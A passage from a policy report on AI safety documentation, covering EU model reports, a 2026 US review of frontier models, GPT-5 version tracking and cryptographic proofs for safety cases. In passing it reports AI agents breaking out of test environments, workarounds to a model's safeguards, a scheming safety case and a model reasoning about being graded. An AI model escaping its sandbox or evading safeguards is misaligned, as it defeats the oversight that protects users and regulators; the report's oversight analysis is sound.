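Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case couldn't find out whether the company had used the case to make a decision, or which changes would invalidate the case. Google has signed the chapter, so the AI Office should get both answers with each new Google model that the chapter covers. The random samples are also useful, because a company can't pick only the flattering ones and the AI Office can ask for more.

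The company has to give the AI Office access to the report by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can't redact anything unless national security law requires it to. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the report can be up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version without delay. The interim version gives the company's reasons for going ahead and describes anything about the model that materially changes the overall risks from AI.

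Suppose a company releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027. If it took the full delay, the test results would arrive on 22 March. For those three weeks, the regulator would have the company's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. The public waited about as long for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

The chapter doesn't require a company to wait for the AI Office's opinion. The one document the AI Office gets earlier is the safety framework, which the company must settle at least two weeks before the release and share, unredacted, within five business days of settling it. The AI Office should therefore know, about a week before the release, which risks the company has decided to accept, even if it hasn't seen how the model compares with the framework.

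### Outside tests, updates and the public summary

The chapter requires independent external evaluators to test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company can go without them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty. It can also go without them for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model scores no higher than an earlier, already assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and there is no other reason to expect more risk from it.

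A company can therefore still argue that a model isn't advanced enough to matter, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, but it has to name a safer model for comparison and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

Evaluators also need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has signed the chapter, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why SecureBio didn't have longer, though other evaluators may have.

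A company must update the report when it has good reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds. The chapter's examples include serious incidents, further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. Computing power was the main distinction in the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro, so a company with a similar product would at least have to consider whether the extra power made a material difference. Companies must also send an update on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe.

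If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. It then has five business days to show the AI Office the updated report, so customers could be using the new version before the regulator reads about it.

The rule on publication is much weaker. Companies need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary gives a high-level account of the results and safeguards, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Companies don't need to publish one for models that count as similarly safe, and the chapter sets no deadline for publishing the rest.

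The wording allows two readings. The better one is that a summary will usually be necessary for a model more capable than any before it, because independent researchers often find risks that companies and regulators miss. But a company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the regulator already has everything.

In practice, SB 53's deadline fills part of this gap for models also released in California. But the European chapter requires companies to assess whether a model could manipulate large numbers of people, and a company could leave those results out of its Californian summary.

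### Who signed, and what the Commission has asked for

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta weren't on the list. Meta had refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, according to Euronews (2025). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but have to show their compliance in another way. Most of the 21 will probably never write a model report, since the experts who drafted the safety and security chapter expected only five to 15 companies to have models advanced enough to require one.

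The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

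The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with it. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and if the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

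Accounts of the requests differ on their date and subject. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, says 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to training data. Both could be partly right, because Mätzler says developers of the most advanced models got additional questions. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

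The Commission became more forceful after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) calls a recall the strongest measure in the AI Act and says the Commission had never before raised it publicly over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

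Those facilities matter because a confidential report is useful only if someone competent reads it. In 2025 the experts who drafted the chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which the AI Office has since launched. An employee who thinks a model report is misleading can use it to tell the AI Office, which is the report's main reader.

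### The American review of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of reviewing AI models' hacking abilities. The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute, among others, would advise them. The agencies had 60 days to design classified tests, and the NSA's director would decide which models were "covered frontier models".

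Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. Unlike the European chapter, the order doesn't call for a written argument that the model is safe, so officials would have to reach their own conclusions from the model and whatever else the company tells them.

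Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance. But the government restricted two companies' newest models before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary process.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with extra safeguards to make the abilities of its more powerful Mythos model suitable for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes how an export ban then required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations,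 and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts a shutdown of nineteen days, which would fit a start on 12 June. The shutdown lasted eighteen days if it is counted only until the department lifted the controls.

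On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI had presented its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the launch and had shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls the first clearance of an American frontier model through a government access process.

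The text of the order and the public statements of Lutnick, Anthropic and OpenAI establish most of this. The reasons for the restrictions depend much more on news reports:

- **Why the government acted against Anthropic.** CNN learned that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the known workarounds "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones.
- **What Anthropic agreed to.** Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Engadget also gives the reported number of organisations that got Mythos 5 first, around 100.
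- **Who intervened over GPT-5.6.** Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays a report in *The Information* that the concerns came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, and that the administration would approve customers case by case.

We know even less about the rules. The order left the definition of a covered model to the agencies. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in early August that the White House intended to keep the whole framework secret. At that point the government had published no criteria for choosing trusted partners or extending a review, and no procedure for developers to challenge a decision. The order doesn't say when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out.

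The table compares the two systems as they stood in the summer of 2026.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government reader | The AI Office | The NSA and other agencies |
| What the company provides | A full written report | Access to the model; OpenAI also gave its plans and partners' details |
| When | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
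| Power to stop a release | Can restrict or recall a model | Officially voluntary, but the government also used export controls |
| Rules the public can read | The AI Act and the code | The order, but not the criteria for applying it |
| Public version | A summary, when necessary | None required |

### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason to keep the evidence confidential is that some of it would help attackers. If a government tests models using its intelligence agencies' knowledge, the choice of tests could also reveal which weaknesses those agencies know about.

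Giving a dangerous model to defenders first can also help. A power company could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. For that to work, the government and the developer need some time before everyone else gets access.

Companies may also be franker with a regulator than with the public. The European model report covers plans for the next six months and new training methods that make models more capable, and no company would willingly publish either. Companies can be more open about their mistakes in private, as Anthropic was with METR.

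The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, warns that federal systems holding such details could become a target. That risk is a reason for governments to collect only what they need and guard it well, but hardly a reason to publish it.

### What secrecy costs

These arguments are good grounds for hiding test results and methods, but much weaker grounds for hiding the rules, the dates and the reasons for a decision, which are what critics of the American review mostly want to see.

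Anthropic's dispute over Fable 5 is a good example. If other public models had similar workarounds, the government either had another reason to single out Fable or treated similar models differently. It may well have had a good reason, because Fable gave the public a version of a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. But outsiders couldn't check, and competitors couldn't tell what they had to do to avoid the same treatment.

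A company also can't contest a decision properly if it doesn't know the standard. De Mooy points out that regulated companies normally get notice, reasons and a way to appeal, even under export controls. Customers had even less information. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Anthropic's models lost access without warning and couldn't know when it would return.

Secret criteria also make favouritism easy. When officials approve customers one at a time, a well-connected company can lobby for early access to a model that gives it an advantage, while a small company or a university may not know whom to ask. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". He has a commercial interest in choosing them himself, but the objection holds even if every choice so far was fair, because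 rejected applicants can't tell whether it was.

Secrecy can also hide a review that was too lenient. A company that completes the American review can tell customers so. The review concerns hacking, but customers could easily assume the government had also checked for biological risks or deception. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, used to publish its assessments of models, but within days of the order the administration reportedly told it to stop.

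The public at least had OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 while the decision was still open. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* summarises the company's claims that the strongest version could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't build a complete working attack on its own in the tests. Security researchers had 13 days to respond to these claims before the public release. They might have given more useful responses if they had known what worried the government.

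The European system has some of these problems too. Outsiders can read the rules, but they don't see the model reports or know whether the AI Office found one inadequate. If a company publishes no summary, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office agreed that none was necessary or never checked.

### What governments could publish safely

Governments already publish some rules while keeping the tests behind them secret. De Mooy gives the example of export controls, which set public limits for things like encryption strength while the assessment methods stay classified. For AI, the government could publicly name the abilities that trigger a review, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and classify the exact tasks it uses to measure them.

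A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, since a company knows before training starts roughly how much it will use. But it would miss models that become more dangerous through additional training that uses little computing power, so it works best as a first screen, so that companies know whether to expect a review.

Dated notices would also reveal very little. A notice could give the model's name, the review's start and end dates, the legal authority and one of a short list of outcomes. De Mooy suggests five: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. For Fable 5, the government might have given notice that it was restricting the model under export law because people could bypass its safeguards against hacking. Attackers would have learned no more than they did from the news, and customers could have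 started looking for another supplier.

The developer should get a fuller explanation, with narrow redactions, and be able to appeal to a different authority. De Mooy also wants the company to be free to release the model if the government runs out of time. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely without giving a reason, but if the reviewers are short of staff, a dangerous model could be released before anyone has finished testing it. Her proposal lets the government continue a restriction if it cites a legal power and explains its decision, which should be enough for the serious cases.

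A delayed summary could give the public most of the rest. Once a company has fixed a weakness, a general description of it is much less useful to attackers. The European chapter has a deadline that governments could copy. When independent evaluators test a model after its release, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Under a similar deadline counted from 1 July, when Anthropic began restoring access, a summary of the Fable 5 case would have been due by mid-August.

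For decisions too sensitive even for that, De Mooy proposes reports to Congress and yearly public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the review would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

The AI Office could do something similar with a public register of model reports. Each entry would record when the report arrived, whether the company had used the 15-day delay, whether independent evaluators had tested the model, and why the company hadn't published a summary, if it hadn't. None of this would expose a safeguard or a trade secret, and the register would show which companies regularly send their evidence late.

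## The GPT-5 system card and changes made after release

Even a system card or a report to a regulator that arrives on time can go out of date when the company changes the model. For example, OpenAI documented GPT-5 at length, but outsiders still can't match the test results to a particular version of the model.

### Which GPT-5 OpenAI tested

OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model. The card mainly covers a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a model that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-thinking. In ChatGPT, software called a router chooses which of them gets each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously, partly on data about when users switch models, so part of the system was bound to change after publication.

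Developers who build GPT-5 into their own products use an application programming interface (API), where the models have different names. They can request gpt-5, an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version, or gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot. OpenAI tells developers that a snapshot locks in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent.

The card doesn't connect the two sets of names, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates*. An auditor who queries the snapshot can't tell whether that snapshot produced the scores in the card. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so the auditor also can't tell which revision of them applied to the tested model.

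The auditor could make a good guess about which version of gpt-5-thinking OpenAI tested. OpenAI says in the card that the API gives direct access to this model, and the snapshot has the same date as the card. But she would have to assume that OpenAI ran every test on the final version. Guessing is harder for gpt-5-main. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, users asked for a dated snapshot of that model so that it wouldn't change after they had published research about it.

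On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The public had no test results for the updated model for 24 days, until OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October. On difficult conversations with people who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the difference in ordinary use was probably much smaller.

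The addendum compares the October model with a version from 15 August, eight days after the original card, which may or may not be the gpt-5-main in that card. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main answered wrongly 47% of the time and the 15 August version 49%. Readers can't tell whether the gap is due to chance or to a slight difference between the models.

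Checking will get harder when OpenAI removes older GPT-5 snapshots from its API, which its developer page *Deprecations* schedules for 11 December 2026. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, lists gpt-5-2025-08-07 among the snapshots to be removed.

### The study of silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience, with no public notice linking it to a named version and a date. To find out how well outsiders could track such changes, they scored nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, services that run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

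They asked 29 questions about the developers, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The table lists what they checked and, where the paper reports it, how many developers met each item.

| Area | Items checked |
|---|---|
| Version names | Names include a version or date (9 of 9); customers can fix an exact version (5); the company documents which version an alias points to (2); API responses identify the version |
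| Change notices | A changelog exists (8); it describes changes in behaviour as well as launches (3 or 4, as the paper gives both figures); it covers safety changes (2); software can read it (2); developers get notifications |
| Chatbot and API | The company discloses which API version its chatbot uses (0 of 7); the changelog covers the chatbot (1 of 7) |
| Retirement of models | A written policy; minimum notice for ordinary models; minimum notice for previews; a period when old and new versions overlap; defined terms; average length of support |
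| Safety tests | The card names the exact version tested (1 of 9); outsiders can match the API model to its tests (0); the company repeats tests after major updates (6); it compares safety between versions (6) and between model sizes (6); it ties its usage policy to versions (0); it publishes numerical results (7) |
| Repeatability | A setting that gives consistent answers; a "seed" that reduces randomness; identifying data with each response |
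| Outside monitoring | The API lists available models; the terms allow people to benchmark the models and publish the results (3 of 9) |

Most questions were worth one point. Numerical answers, such as notice periods, earned up to three, and on a few questions companies earned a point for each item they provided. The maximum score was 37, or 35 for companies without a comparable chatbot. One researcher did all the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

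The developers averaged 16.4 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's because its maximum possible score was lower. The hosts had four separate criteria. Six of the seven hosts met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two.

The researchers also tried to trace each developer's latest safety document to the model on sale. For a complete link, the document had to identify the exact version, that version had to be available through the API, and the methods had to be clear enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The researchers found no complete link at any of the nine companies.

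Anthropic came closest, by stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its tests on the final released snapshot. But some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't expect to reproduce those scores. They also have to trust that the API is running the version it lists.

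The study shows that companies could change their models without outsiders knowing, but not how often they do. Its most striking example is DeepSeek, which kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded those releases in its public notes, so they weren't silent by the study's definition. The low scores reflect only what the public can see, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. Meta's score is less certain than the others because its API was partly closed to the public. Much of the evidence dates from around May 2026, before OpenAI adopted some of the practices described below.

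A system card can also be accurate for one hosting service and wrong for another. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Running a model at lower numerical precision saves computing power but can change its answers, and Together AI is the only host in the study that discloses the precision it uses for each model.

The finding that six developers restrict benchmarking is probably too harsh. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking directly. The other five have clauses about competing products that could arguably cover it, but outsiders regularly publish tests of these companies' models, as Parv Mahajan and a co-author did with GPT-5.2 Pro. The clauses might still deter a cautious university, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

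### What better records would cost

The study suggests three improvements: fixed version names, notices of changes, and a link between each test and the version a company sells. Abraham and Bucknall mention the drawbacks only in general terms, as compliance work, more exposure to audits and less flexibility. The drawbacks probably differ a lot from one improvement to another.

OpenAI already dates its API snapshots, so naming a snapshot in a system card would take almost no effort. Keeping old snapshots available is harder because they take up hardware that could run newer models. A company could use less hardware by keeping them available only to auditors.

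Change notices take staff time to write, and a detailed notice about a new safety filter could help people bypass the filter. Most readers would need only the date, the affected versions and the general purpose of the change.

Linking tests to versions could delay a release. If a company changes a model after testing it, it would have to repeat the tests or state which results came from the earlier version. The second option would take little work and give readers most of what they need. Proving the link to someone who doesn't trust the company would require technical tools such as cryptographic hashes, which Replicate already uses to identify the models it hosts.

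### Which changes need a new document

A card can become outdated in several ways, and the right response depends on what the company changed.

| Change | Effect on the existing card | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, for example through further training | Any score could be out of date | New tests and an addendum, or a new card after a large change |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | Behaviour may differ, but abilities mostly stay the same | A log entry, and new safety tests if answers shift noticeably |
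| Safety filters, which block some requests and answers | Scores for the model alone stay correct, but users get more or less protection | A log entry, and an amended account of the safeguards if protection gets weaker |
| Usage policy | Test results stay correct, but customers may do different things with the model | A dated policy, with old versions available |

In 2025, after a new version of GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI returned to an earlier version and adjusted that version's system prompt. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

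Changes to filters are easier to miss because OpenAI runs many of its published safety tests without them. The company updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) indicates that the new version did worse than its predecessor on requests for prohibited sexual content. OpenAI therefore relied on an extra safeguard to keep graphic material from users. If it later loosened that safeguard, the published scores would still be correct, but users would see more graphic material.

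Usage policies probably don't need to be tied to individual models, although Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for policies that cover a whole service. One policy for all models is easier for customers to follow. The auditor could answer the question about GPT-5 just as well with an archive of dated policies.

Laws and codes tend to use vague terms for these decisions, such as California's "substantially modified". Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

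- **Capability.** A company re-evaluates the model fully if a change moves its benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly alters what it refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability.
- **Drift.** A company updates its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a set limit.
- **Component.** A company logs any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, router, tools or computing budget within a fixed period.

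They leave the limits open. The capability trigger also seems too broad in at least one respect. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly changed how ChatGPT answered people in distress, so it could have required a full re-evaluation, including tests of biological weapons capabilities. OpenAI instead repeated its tests of prohibited content, attempts to bypass safeguards, image inputs and factual errors. That seems about right, though a quick check of dangerous capabilities would have been worthwhile because further training can have unexpected effects.

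### How companies amend their cards

OpenAI often publishes an addendum when it updates a model. This saves work, but readers may need several documents to understand one system. The GPT-5.1 addendum, for example, has new test scores but refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards.

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it published a separate card the same day, a clear improvement on the 24-day wait in 2025. The update applied to ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the earlier versions of Sol and Luna. Two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore get different models. OpenAI calls them the July and August versions in the card, which helps but is less precise than a snapshot name.

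OpenAI also edits system cards after publishing them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log with six entries from September 2026. In one, OpenAI explains that it corrected health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. In another, it says it rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded and removed a chart that it thought could confuse readers. Other companies also correct their cards, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview card.

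In May 2025 OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page for safety test results that change between system cards. OpenAI said it would update the page "periodically" with results from tests of prohibited content, attempts to bypass safeguards, factual errors and conflicting instructions. These results could show customers whether a model had become less reliable since its release. But OpenAI gave no schedule for updates, and the page included only some of its tests and none for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

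By November 2026, OpenAI was listing its cards and updates together on another page, *Deployment safety*. GPT-6 Luna had one update labelled October 2026 and another dated 29 October, so even the month may not be enough to identify a version.

Old versions of the documents are only partly available. On 3 August, OpenAI added a dated passage to the web version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Readers can compare that version with a PDF dated 9 July, the day of release. For the Astra card, the log shows that OpenAI removed a chart, but readers need an earlier copy to see it. Outsiders keep some copies. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded edits to the GPT-5 card's page in August 2026 that affected only links to other articles. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to see companies' documentation from up to a year earlier.

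Scores are difficult to compare over time, even for a reader who has every old card. OpenAI warns in its cards that scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. It also changes its tests and grading methods. A customer who sees a different score for the same model name may not know whether the model or the test has changed.

### If the model changes every day

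A log of changes made after release can be useful even if people rarely read it. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, an investigator will want to know what the company changed the day before. Companies can reasonably object that they adjust prompts, filters and routers so often that nobody would read a constant stream of reports. But software could record most of these changes automatically, and the company would only need to write a public explanation when a change passed a threshold.

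The threshold should apply to the total change since the card was published, because small changes can add up. Suppose a company must update its card if the model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls by five percentage points. If daily changes each lower the rate by half a point, comparing each day's model with the previous day's would never trigger an update, while comparing it with the model in the card would trigger one on the tenth day.

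A threshold that is too low would produce false alarms. On a test like SimpleQA, with 4,000 questions and scores near 50%, a difference of about two points can arise by chance. A one-point threshold would therefore often require an update when nothing important had changed.

Companies could also learn to keep their scores steady on the fixed questions while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect either to solve this completely. Outside testers would also need access to the chatbot itself, since none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which version the chatbot uses.

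A company should make urgent fixes, such as blocking a newly discovered way around its filters, immediately and log them afterwards. A monthly summary would probably be enough for routine changes, as long as the company tells customers about new model weights or weaker safeguards on the day of the change.

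## Proving what a safety document said and when

Outsiders can catch a company editing a published system card by comparing it with an old copy. But if a company keeps a safety case private and publishes it a year later, they have no old copy to compare and have to trust that nobody has rewritten it. Cryptography can solve this problem cheaply. It can also tie a document to a particular model or test, though the methods for that are slower and less mature. No AI developer appears to have used any of these methods on a system card, risk report or safety case.

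### A hash published on decision day

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. One common type has 64 characters, whether the file contains one sentence or 186 pages. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from a good hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

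A company could therefore publish the hash of its safety case on the day it decides to release a model, and keep the case private. If it publishes the case a year later, anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the original hash. A match means the text hasn't changed. Computing the hash takes less than a second.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, after the model's release. If it had published a hash of its test results on release day and the hashed file with the card, outsiders could have confirmed that the results already existed when the model came out.

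The hash will match only if the file is exactly the same. Opening and resaving a document can change hidden details, such as the date of the last edit, which changes the hash.

Short or predictable text needs extra protection because outsiders can guess it. If a company hashes a one-line record that reads "Cyber risk level: High", an outsider who guesses the wording can hash the sentence with each possible risk level and see which result matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every possible 128-bit value would take about ten billion billion years. The company keeps the value secret until it publishes the text, then publishes both so that readers can recompute the hash. If it loses the value, it can no longer prove what the record said.

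Long documents can be guessable too. If a company reuses most of the published safety case for its previous model, an outsider may know everything except a few scores. Adding a random value every time is simplest.

A dishonest company could also hash several versions of a safety case with different conclusions, then reveal whichever one makes it look best after an accident. To rule this out, companies would have to publish each hash with a label that names the model, the decision and the version. Competitors could then see that a company has made a decision. This hardly matters on the day of a public release, but it could matter if staff start using the model months earlier. The company could then publish only the hash and give the label to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

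### Trusted dates and public logs

A hash on the company's own website is weak evidence of when a document existed, because the company could add the hash later and backdate the page. To solve this, the company can send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with a digital signature that only the service can produce but anyone can check. The service never sees the document. The idea is much older than today's AI companies. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) cites a 1993 paper on making digital timestamps more efficient and reliable.

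People still have to trust the timestamping service not to backdate timestamps, so a careful company might use two unrelated services. A timestamp also shows only that the text existed by a certain time, and the company could have written it months earlier.

A company can privately timestamp five versions of a document and show people only one. To prevent this, the hashes need to be in a transparency log, where everyone can see how many there are.

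Web certificates are the best working example. When you visit your bank's website, your browser relies on a certificate from an outside organisation vouching that the site belongs to the bank. If a criminal tricks or hacks that organisation, he can get a certificate for the bank's address, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, so the bank can look for any it didn't request. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging AI agents' actions, the system now protects billions of certificates.

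The log's operator can prove that a particular entry is in the log, and that today's log still contains everything from yesterday's. *Right to History* cites a calculation that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

But the proofs are useful only if people check them. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to a regulator and another to journalists. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the signed summaries that the operator gives to different people. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that keeps signed records of automated policy decisions. The system has no witnesses or public service, and the paper therefore describes its records as only local evidence.

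A log of safety documents would also need people to check for missing entries. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so websites can't easily skip it. Nothing similar would stop a company from releasing a model without logging its safety case. Somebody would have to notice that a released model had no entry in the log, or that the log had two entries for the same decision. An evaluator such as METR could do this in a few minutes a week, since even a busy company makes only a few dozen such decisions a year. A legal duty to log the documents would give the people checking the log something to enforce.

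### Publishing one section of a private safety case

The hash of a whole file is useful only if the company eventually publishes the whole file. If it blacks out one paragraph, the hash no longer matches and readers can't check the rest. The company can avoid this by hashing the parts separately and then combining the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree.

Suppose a company's board meets on Wednesday 3 March 2027 to consider a safety case in eight sections. That morning the company adds a different random value to each section and hashes each one. It then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four hashes, and repeats this to get two and then one, called the root. The company enters the root in a public log along with the model's name, the decision and the number of sections, which is all the public learns about the safety case.

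On Monday 8 March an outside reviewer receives all eight sections and their random values. She repeats the calculation and gets the same root as in the log, so she knows she has the text the company logged before the meeting. If someone had softened section 6 over the weekend, the roots would differ.

In June the company publishes section 3, which covers tests of the model's hacking ability. It keeps the other seven sections private, including one that explains how it monitors the model. It also publishes section 3's random value and three other hashes. A reader then makes four calculations.

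| The reader hashes | Together with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Its random value | The hash of section 3 |
| The hash of section 3 | The hash of section 4 | The hash for sections 3 and 4 |
| The hash for sections 3 and 4 | The hash for sections 1 and 2 | The hash for sections 1 to 4 |
| The hash for sections 1 to 4 | The hash for sections 5 to 8 | The root |

If this root matches the one in the log, section 3 hasn't changed since the morning of 3 March. Three extra hashes are enough because each step doubles the number of sections covered. Checking one paragraph of a 1,000-paragraph safety case would take only ten. The company has to choose the divisions before it logs the root, so if it might later want to remove single sentences, it has to hash each sentence separately.

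The random values protect the private sections from guessing. The reader in this example receives the hash of section 4. If that section contained only a risk level, then without a random value she could find it by hashing each possible level and comparing the results. Each section needs its own value, because publishing section 3 would reveal a shared one.

If the company revises the safety case in response to the reviewer's comments, it logs a new root with a new version number. The public can then see that the case changed after the board meeting. To show what changed, the company could publish the same section from both versions.

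A reader who sees only section 3 can't use this method to check whether section 5 contradicts it. Someone still has to read the whole document and judge the redactions, as METR has done for Anthropic.

### Tang's proposal for linking tests to models

A company can change a model without changing the safety case that describes it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discusses this problem in a short August 2026 post. SpaceXAI had asked Tang to help publish the "For You" recommendation engine. Publishing only the weights could have helped fraudsters and wouldn't have shown which system was in use. Tang sees the same problem with AI models.

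Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes three steps:

1. The company publishes a hash of each version it deploys, as part of the model's name. It also makes it possible to replay the model's answers by running it in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
2. The company runs the system card's tests inside secure hardware, which produces a permanent record with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and evidence of which software ran.
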